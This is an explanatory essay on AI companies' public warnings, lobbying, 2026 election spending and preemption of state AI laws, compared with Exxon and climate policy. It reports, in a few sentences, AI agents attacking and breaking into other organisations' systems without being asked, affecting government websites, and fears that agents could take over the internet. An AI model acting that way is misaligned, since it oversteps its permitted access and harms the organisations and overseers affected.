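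In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions or justify "drastic measures". His successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change in 2013.

Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, but anyone can repeat their comparison of forecasts with temperatures. The doubt Exxon expressed in public is a much likelier cause of policy delay than its secrecy. Its forecasts were about as good as everyone else's, its scientists published some of them, and governments had had the Charney report since 1979. The study therefore counts against one popular account, that Exxon delayed policy by hiding what it knew.

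### What the heads of AI companies said

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not call for any particular rule. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of researchers.

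Later requests were more specific. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares the plans that the same three men had published by July 2026. Four company heads gave the next warnings within nine hours of each other on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes another round of warnings, on 30 November, as begging to be stopped.

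| Date | Who | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and hundreds of researchers | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction |
| By July 2026 | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, separately | Independent testing and a US-led body |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk | Slower development, with outside evaluators inside the companies |
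| 30 November 2026 | Amodei | A law that includes government power to block training or release |
| 30 November 2026 | Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Shared limits on how far AI may surpass people |
| 30 November 2026 | Hassabis | A global pact to keep AI under human control |

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) bases its September warning on two recent developments. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because he thought the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers.

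Observers explain the warnings in three ways. The executives may believe what they say. They may be drawing attention away from the harm their products already do, hoping for weak rules that they can write themselves. Or they may want strict rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

### Evidence that the executives mean it

Exxon's private documents contradicted its public statements. Much less private material has come out of the AI companies, but it mostly agrees with their public statements. Emails disclosed in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that in May 2015, before the company existed, Altman told him it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI and proposed that someone other than Google should develop it first. If anything, staff seem more alarmed than their companies' public statements suggest. VandeHei and Allen recount that many employees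 at OpenAI and Anthropic have recently come to believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones.

The companies have also made some commercial sacrifices. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, though a company may have other reasons to put off a listing. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Amodei adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but this claim is hard for an outsider to check.

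Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." Anthropic had filed for a share sale by late October.

However, continuing the work is weak evidence of insincerity, because a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals. An executive could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Better evidence is how the companies responded when a legislature proposed to bind all of them at once, as California's did with SB 1047 in 2024.

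OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, and OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. Musk supported it, although it would have covered his own AI company. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but one of the changes it had sought limited the state's power to sue a company before any harm occurred. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

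The companies' fear is probably real, but it did not reliably lead them to support a binding rule. That could change. The requests of November 2026 go well beyond SB 1047, but no legislature has yet voted on a bill of that kind, so it is unclear which companies would lobby for one.

### The charge that the warnings are a distraction

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies. Cigarette executives met in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about future threats, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look small by comparison and implies that only the people who build AI can control it.

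Kayser-Bril's main evidence is timing. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act in 2023, and until then its officials had mostly worried about documented harms. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech, and seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. He also points out that Musk and other executives had called for a moratorium on new models in March 2023, and that none of them observed it.

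Later events fit the theory less well. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept its rules on existing uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and concern about future risks led the EU to add duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission's main proposal to postpone parts of the Act came more than two years after the speech, and its stated aim was to make European business more competitive. In California, Newsom signed the bills on present harms and vetoed the one on catastrophes, which is the opposite of what the distraction theory predicts.

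The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 on three survey experiments with about 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but it did not make them less worried about bias or misinformation. The experiments measured public concern, though, and legislatures are less able than the public to take on a new concern without neglecting others.

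Kayser-Bril's argument about self-written rules is better supported. The United States responded to the warnings of 2023 with voluntary commitments and to those of September 2026 with a voluntary accord, which the companies signed at the White House 17 days after Amodei's essay. Karpf expects little from such arrangements. He says banks tolerate resident supervisors because the law requires them to, whereas an evaluator who works at Anthropic's invitation will either want a job there or be outmatched by its staff. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

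In 2026 the companies were asking for more regulation than the government was willing to impose. In his November essay, Amodei calls for Congress to make checks compulsory. Weak rules may suit the companies, but the administration also did not want strong ones.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the process by which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is normal, and that industries seek regulation because it can keep competitors out.

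In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Sacks is a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. He repeated the charge against Amodei's November plan, arguing that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb but a small firm can't.

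A fixed compliance cost does weigh more heavily on small companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a company with $50 million in revenue spends 40%. But the problem shrinks if the rule exempts small companies, as SB 53 does from most of its duties. Sacks was especially concerned about the many small custom models that businesses make for themselves, and a law on the most advanced models need not cover those. The drawback of the exemption is that some small models may be dangerous too, particularly ones that anyone can download and modify.

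Some of Anthropic's conduct does fit the charge. Karpf observes that its proposals would require rivals to adopt practices it already follows. A draft Anthropic bill that leaked in October 2026 would have overridden many state laws, a step the company had opposed. Mowshowitz (2026), who is sympathetic to the company's aims, judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Anthropic says it accepts overriding state laws only in exchange for rigorous federal rules. One of its senior policy staff soon retreated from parts of the bill.

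Other proposals are harder to explain as an attack on competitors. A limit on how fast companies may improve their models restricts the leading company, which in late 2026 was Anthropic itself. But if the limit restricts everyone, it could also help the leader keep its lead.

In September Sacks proposed his own test by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Amodei disclosed the six-week delay in his November essay, which Sacks dismissed as regulatory capture. Six weeks may be too short to pass the test, but Sacks never said how long would be enough.

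Sacks has interests too. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether he was being hypocritical, given that he and other White House advisers came from wealthy parts of the technology industry. He would rather rely on product liability, under which injured people sue the company afterwards. That works well for ordinary defects, but a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to prevent the largest disasters.

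People who want much stricter regulation share part of his suspicion. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, said that regulation "should never come from industry", according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to resist regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

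Even if the charge is true, the companies are not necessarily delaying anything. The economist Bruce Yandle noticed that both Baptists and bootleggers favoured laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the laws increased their sales. Such an alliance can get a law passed sooner. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits, partly because it hoped to sell the replacements. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol a year later. Capture is a reason to read a bill closely, but it is more likely to make a rule worse than to delay it.

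### Where the manufactured doubt came from

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, considered whether scepticism about AI would be politicised, as scepticism about the harms of tobacco and oil had been. His paper *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* defines politicised scepticism as doubt expressed in public for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. He found only hints of it at the time, but thought companies might use it once regulation threatened their profits.

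He also gave reasons it would work unusually well. Many of the relevant experts would work for the companies, as if tobacco growers were the main authorities on lung cancer. Computer scientists had been sceptical of grand claims about AI for decades, so it would be easy to find doubters without paying them. The question would also be hard to settle because it lacks the simple physics that climate scientists can rely on.

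The prediction was wrong about the heads of the leading laboratories. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have raised alarm about their own field. Baum had also allowed for this, suggesting that companies might voice concern to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise that they care about nature.

Doubt about the danger came from elsewhere in the industry. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, ridiculed the idea that AI would take over the world, and the investor Marc Andreessen called such fears a moral panic. Both may well have believed what they said. LeCun had held his view for years, and no private document has emerged to contradict either of them. Exxon's internal research, by contrast, contradicted its public statements about climate change.

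Trade associations offer a closer parallel. NetChoice, which counts Google among its members, signed the 2024 letter that called the harms in SB 1047 "entirely theoretical". The head of Google's AI laboratory had signed the extinction statement the year before. An association does not speak for every member on every point, but Google benefited from both positions.

Companies that warn about extinction can also demand proof of more immediate harms. Kayser-Bril notes that Meta and YouTube, on trial in 2026 over claims that their products are addictive, brought experts who argued that the evidence was too weak to blame them. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 without denying the danger. It argued that another level of government should deal with it, an objection that scientific evidence cannot resolve.

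### How a warning can slow policy

A company that warns that its product could destroy civilisation is also claiming that the product is very powerful. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Congress in 2024 that policy discussions often treat talk of human-level AI as either a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while the engineers are entirely serious about building it. A listener who believes that a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real should learn nothing about the danger from it.

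People who discount AI companies' warnings may then discount warnings from people with nothing to sell. Climate warnings came mostly from government and university scientists, whose salaries did not depend on the oil price. In AI, an independent researcher who says much the same thing as Amodei can look like part of his sales effort. Even the two former Anthropic safety researchers who raised the alarm days before the September essay could be taken for insiders promoting their field.

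Lawmakers in Washington clearly discount the executives' warnings. They told Curi that executives alternate between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in a single appearance. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary", and Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, said that nobody should trust billionaires to keep people safe. Both distrust the executives, but Moreno wants less alarm, whereas Khanna's remark is an argument for the government to take over the job of keeping people safe.

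It is much less clear that this distrust has delayed a law. Eleven weeks passed between Amodei's first essay and his second without new legislation, but that is a short time for Congress. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) points out that Congress had already spent years failing to agree on privacy and social media. Some legislators responded to the September warnings by begging the Speaker of the House to keep the chamber in session. The distrust gave opponents such as Sacks a ready reply, but Congress might well have done nothing anyway.

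### What the companies still keep private

Exxon's secrecy mattered little because other scientists could study the same atmosphere, but nobody outside an AI company can study a model it has not released. On 30 November, for example, cryptographers learned of a new way to attack recent encryption standards because Anthropic chose to disclose that unreleased models had found it. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers took it seriously enough to form an emergency review group.

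Companies publish a lot, and Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages. But in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in key areas across the industry, and listed testing before release among the subjects outsiders knew too little about. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it withholds some information because it would help people who want to do harm, and some, such as details of computing and training, because it is commercially sensitive. The first is a good reason, but any company would give the second, including one with something to hide.

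Anthropic has responded by letting outsiders see what it won't publish. It has given a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its findings. Critics reply that Anthropic could withdraw the access at any time.

Incidents are harder to track because outsiders may not know that one has happened. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all announced in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which suggests they were not trying to conceal everything. But when Amodei met Trump in late September, he did not mention incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published an account the next evening, a Friday. One official told Curi that "they were hiding the ball"; Anthropic says it briefed the government once its reviews were complete.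 A delay of days or weeks is far shorter than Exxon's decades, but officials cannot judge delays in disclosing incidents they have not yet heard about.

The general warnings may also distract from narrower statements. A chief executive can say that AI might end civilisation and, in the same week, that the model now on sale is safe enough to use. Only the claim about the model affects this year's revenue, so a company has most reason to mislead people about that. If internal tests contradicted such a claim, the comparison with Exxon would be fair, even if the company's leaders had signed many warnings about extinction. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. No comparable law protected Exxon's scientists in 1982, when the company circulated its warming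 forecast to managers in a briefing marked as proprietary.

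## AI industry money in the 2026 US elections

On 30 November 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, joined Sam Altman in calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Fourteen months earlier, he and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political network that opposes strict AI regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave $1 million to a rival network, Public First, which supports more regulation. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms. Nearly all the candidates they backed in safe seats won, but most of those they backed in close November races lost.

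### Why a few companies can outweigh millions of citizens

A numerical example illustrates Mancur Olson's argument about concentrated interests. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI companies $200 million and would be worth $10 to each of 200 million adults. The companies would lose $1 billion and the public would gain $2 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company would pay up to $20 million (10% of $200 million) for a campaign that cut the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points. A citizen has only $10 at stake, can hardly change the result by writing to a senator, and will benefit anyway if other people get the rule passed.

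The five companies also have a free-riding problem, since each would like the other four to pay. Olson thought small groups could overcome this problem more easily. Five companies can see which of them is not contributing, and one of them may have enough at stake to pay for the whole campaign.

The stakes in AI may be much larger than in this example. Alex Bores, a New York legislator whom Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat, told NOTUS that $100 million was like a venture capital investment for its donors, "because their returns could be trillions." If $1 trillion were at stake, spending $100 million would break even on average with only a one in ten thousand chance of changing the outcome.

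### The Global Climate Coalition

Companies that expected to lose from climate policy founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, just a year after Hansen's testimony. Its members included oil companies such as Exxon, BP and Shell, as well as carmakers, electric utilities and trade associations. The coalition opposed binding limits on emissions, stressed the uncertainty of the science and warned Americans that the Kyoto Protocol would raise petrol prices. BP left in the run-up to Kyoto and Shell in 1998. The coalition closed in about 2002, after President George W. Bush rejected the treaty. According to State Department briefing notes from 2001, he rejected it partly because of the coalition's input. Officials sometimes flatter lobbyists, but the notes are still unusually direct evidence that a lobby affected a decision.

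The sociologist Robert Brulle estimated in 2018 that organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying Congress on climate change between 2000 and 2016. Fossil fuel, transport and utility companies spent roughly ten times as much as environmental groups and renewable energy companies. Spending peaked in 2009, when the House passed a bill to cap emissions, which later died in the Senate. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated in 2019 that lobbying reduced that bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. Their estimate depends on a model of what would have happened without the lobbying, but it suggests that lobbying partly explains the bill's failure.

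### Who paid for the two AI networks

Both AI networks work mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give to candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and has one super PAC for each party. Its main aim is a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a spending tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. Its founders copied the structure of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, with which it shares a strategist.

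Leading the Future's super PACs reported raising $80.8 million. About $75 million of that came from three sources that gave $25 million each: the Brockmans and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that by April the network had announced a total of more than $140 million, including its affiliates. One affiliate is a non-profit that does not have to name its donors.

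Public First has two party arms, run by former members of Congress from each party. According to WYSU (2026), Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's non-profit parent, Public First Action, in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". Public First Action opposes freezing state AI laws unless adequate federal safeguards replace them.

Anthropic gave money to Public First Action on the condition that it not be used to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Public First Action gave about $15.4 million to the network's Democratic arm, according to the donations listed in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026). If the group kept to the condition, that money came from other donors, whose identities are not public. The condition also matters less than it seems to,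 because Anthropic's money can pay for the group's other work and free other donations for elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known funders | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Anthropic, Amodei and other Anthropic staff |
| Main aim | Light regulation under one federal framework | Stronger safeguards, including state laws |
| Spending on federal races | $37.3 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
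| Largest bet | $8.2 million against Bores | At least $13.2 million for Bores |
| General election spending by 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |

The totals for Public First come from Citation Needed's *Public First*, and the general election figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept.

Leading the Future's spending is also hard to trace. In May the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the Federal Election Commission that the network's party arms had paid nearly all their bills through shell companies, which hid the real suppliers (Campaign Legal Center, *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. As of October the commission had too few members to rule on the complaint.

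### The race against Alex Bores

Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, helped write the RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban. The resulting law is close to California's SB 53 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

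Bores then ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, and Public First's Democratic arm spent $15 million supporting him. Other groups that favour regulation also spent money, bringing the total on both sides to $27 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). The term "proxy war" is only roughly right, because the money on OpenAI's side came from its president and investors, and Anthropic had barred the use of its main gift in elections.

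Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Neither network had backed Lasher, but former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind him. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores.

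Bores's defeat is hard to call a victory for Leading the Future, because Lasher had been the favourite anyway and is likely to vote on AI as Bores would have. Public First and its allies backed Bores, who lost even though more than twice as much AI money was spent for him as against him.

Adam Kovacevich, who founded Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. If ten legislators quietly decide not to introduce an AI bill because of what happened to Bores, the $8.2 million was well spent. There would be no public record of those decisions, because legislators don't vote on bills that nobody introduces. But Bores also attracted about $19 million in support for his position, so an ambitious legislator could draw the opposite lesson.

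### Safe seats and close races

Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates by July, of whom 25 had won their primaries and one had lost, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

These records show very little about influence. A network that backs 30 candidates, each with a 95% chance of winning without its help, should expect 28 or 29 winners even if its money has no effect. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann. Both won more than half the vote and avoided a run-off, which Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* cites as a sign that neither race was ever close.

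The crypto network Fairshake is a larger example. Its spokesman said that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

The distinction between crypto and AI money matters just as much, because many headlines combined them. Together the two industries spent about $250 million, of which roughly $170 million came from crypto. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the day after the election. But most of the money spent on the losing side came from crypto groups, which spent more than $64 million failing to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in Ohio. The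 two networks do overlap, because Andreessen Horowitz and its executives fund both (Duong, 2026).

The close races involving AI money looked like this, using White's figures except for South Carolina, where Citation Needed has a later count:

| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
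| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |
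| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Ricketts won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance campaigns for stronger regulation.

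Every losing candidate whom AI groups had supported in these races was a Republican, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Two Democrats backed by groups that focus on AI regulation won. You Can Push Back spent $977,000 supporting Manny Rutinel in the Colorado primary, by White's count, and Guardrails Alliance backed Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan, according to Curi (2026) in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*. Marques lost with support from the network that wants more regulation, and Graham lost with support from the one that wants less. The losses therefore show almost as little about the power of AI money as the wins in safe seats do.

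Both networks had largely avoided such contests anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores alone, but that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

### When the money became an issue

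Observers told Sledge that the networks had held back because they underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI. Some evidence supports this. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and voters sided against AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election night, Stan reports. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In a poll of likely voters in three states, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by an AI super PAC. But Guardrails Alliance commissioned that poll, and people who tell a pollster they dislike a donor may still vote for their usual party.

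Curi found that the networks' television and digital ads mostly avoided AI, which suggests that the networks knew it was a poor selling point. The same thing happened in the Illinois primaries in March, where AI and crypto groups ran ads promising to fight Donald Trump, but the spending still became controversial (Fortune (2026)).

But Leading the Future had another good reason to stay out of close races. An industry that needs support from both parties takes a risk when it spends against a candidate who may win. Fairshake had claimed credit for ending Brown's Senate career in 2024, and it now has to deal with a senator who won despite its opposition.

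Polls suggest that voters were wary of AI but considered most other issues more important. In an NBC News poll from March, 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. When Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue.

Olson's argument helps explain why data centres moved voters more than catastrophic risk did. The burdens of a data centre fall heavily on the people who live near it, so they have a reason to organise. The benefit of preventing a global disaster is spread across everyone, and nobody can point to a disaster that a rule prevented. A candidate who wins by opposing a data centre has no particular mandate to require safety tests.

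### A divided industry with fewer allies

Fossil fuel companies could appeal to people far outside their industry. A carbon price affects drivers, farmers, steelworkers and anyone who heats a home, and the Global Climate Coalition's warnings about petrol prices gave them a reason to oppose climate policy. Rules on advanced AI can be much narrower. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to the largest developers, and few voters would notice the cost of complying. AI companies therefore have fewer natural allies against this kind of rule than oil companies had against climate policy.

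AI companies are also more divided over regulation than fossil fuel companies were. Olson's theory predicts that companies facing the cost of regulation will band together against it, but Anthropic has funded a group that campaigns for it. The main pro-regulation network's spending has been of the same order of magnitude as its opponent's. Environmental groups rarely came close to matching their opponents' spending in the fight over climate policy.

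A divided industry can still block a law. BP and Shell left the Global Climate Coalition and later joined a group of companies that asked Congress to cap emissions, but the 2009 bill still failed. The AI industry is also only partly divided. Meta has put $45 million into a super PAC that fights state AI bills, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). The company also launched a committee to back technology-friendly candidates in California's state races. States have led on AI regulation over the past three years (Jenkins, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, 2026), so this money may have more effect than a larger sum spent on Congress.

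### Influence between elections

Companies and other groups spent a record $130 million on federal AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026). AI super PACs spent far less than that on federal races in the whole election cycle. Brulle's estimate implies a similar average for climate lobbying, about $120 million a year, though those older dollars were worth more. Both lobbying figures are approximate because US lobbyists must disclose which issues they worked on but not how much they spent on each.

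OpenAI and Anthropic both set company lobbying records in the first quarter of 2026, when 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent a combined $20 million on lobbying on all subjects (Issue One, *New report details how Big Tech injects huge sums*, 2026). More than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI (Tanglis and O'Grady, *Generative Influence*, 2026). Some of them represent industries that fear AI. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, in the same range as the chipmaker Nvidia, Bloomberg Government reports. Record companies are a concentrated interest opposing the AI industry, but they have much more reason to lobby about copyright than about human extinction.

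AI companies and executives also gave directly to the leaders of both parties. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists $108,887 for Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. These sums are small next to $8.2 million, but they meant the industry would have given money to the leader of whichever party won.

The history of climate policy suggests that the midterms may not have ended the AI industry's influence. Bill Clinton won the presidency in 1992 and proposed a broad energy tax the next year, when Democrats held both houses of Congress. The House passed it, but after intense lobbying by energy companies and manufacturers, the Senate replaced it with a petrol tax of 4.3 cents a gallon. Although the energy industry's opponents had won the election, the industry needed to persuade only a few Democratic senators.

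Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act fit this pattern better than anything in the midterms does. Technology companies had lobbied against the act, and the changes removed its release ban six months before Bores lost his primary. As with SB 53's audits, the ban might have been dropped even without the lobbying, since Hochul had her own reasons to want New York's law to match California's. But a specific provision was removed after companies objected to it. No comparable change can yet be linked to the election spending, and the Congress it helped elect does not meet until January 2027.

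In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge said the networks may only want "a few friends in Congress", because a few members can be enough to stop regulation. That is true of blocking a bill, which 41 of the 100 senators can usually do. But Leading the Future also wants Congress to pass a law that overrides state laws, which takes a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Losing close races hurts that plan much more than it hurts the industry's ability to block new federal rules.

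## The fight over overriding state AI laws and the two US parties

Republican leaders have tried since May 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, yet almost every Republican senator voted against the first attempt. The leaders want preemption, a federal measure that overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. Their effort has set Republicans against each other as well as against Democrats. Climate policy also used to divide politicians within parties as well as between them, before a person's position on it became a mark of party loyalty.

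### How climate became a party issue

George H. W. Bush promised during his 1988 campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect", and for years afterwards Democratic and Republican voters differed little on the subject. Gallup has often asked Americans when the effects of global warming will begin. In 1997, about half of each party said they had already begun. By 2008, Dunlap and McCright reported, 76% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans said so, a gap of 34 points. By 2021 the gap was more than 50 points.

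Party differences in congressional votes on the environment widened in the early 1990s, while most voters still agreed about warming. Only eight House Republicans voted for the 2009 bill to cap emissions, and no Republican in either chamber voted for the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate law Congress has passed.

Republican and Democratic voters still barely differed on climate change in 1997, nine years after Hansen's testimony. Warnings about advanced AI have been prominent only since 2023, so agreement between the two parties' voters today is weak evidence that they will still agree in 2035.

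### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill by a single vote. One clause would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years and put no federal rules in their place. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate commerce committee, rewrote the clause so that states regulating AI would lose federal broadband money. He argued that a patchwork of state laws would hold American companies back against China.

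Several Republicans objected. Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had voted for the bill without knowing the clause was there. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, organised a letter from Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it and proposed removing the clause. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

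Fewer senators opposed the clause than the margin suggests. Without Blackburn, Cruz no longer had the votes to keep it, and his allies gained nothing by supporting a clause that would fail anyway. Even Cruz voted to remove it. The Senate had held a similar vote in 1997, when it resolved 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the economy. John Kerry, who wanted a climate treaty, voted for that resolution along with senators who wanted none. Blackburn's position in 2025 was also narrower than her vote suggests, because she wanted Congress to protect children and privacy before it blocked state AI laws.

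Still, the vote mattered. California signed SB 53 three months later, and under the moratorium it would probably have been unable to enforce it.

### Lawsuits, money and pressure on the states

Republican lawmakers revived the idea that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out. Trump instead signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*). The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

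On 20 March 2026, the White House released a framework urging Congress to preempt state AI laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that neither the president nor an agency has the power to override state laws. No court had settled the question by the end of November 2026.

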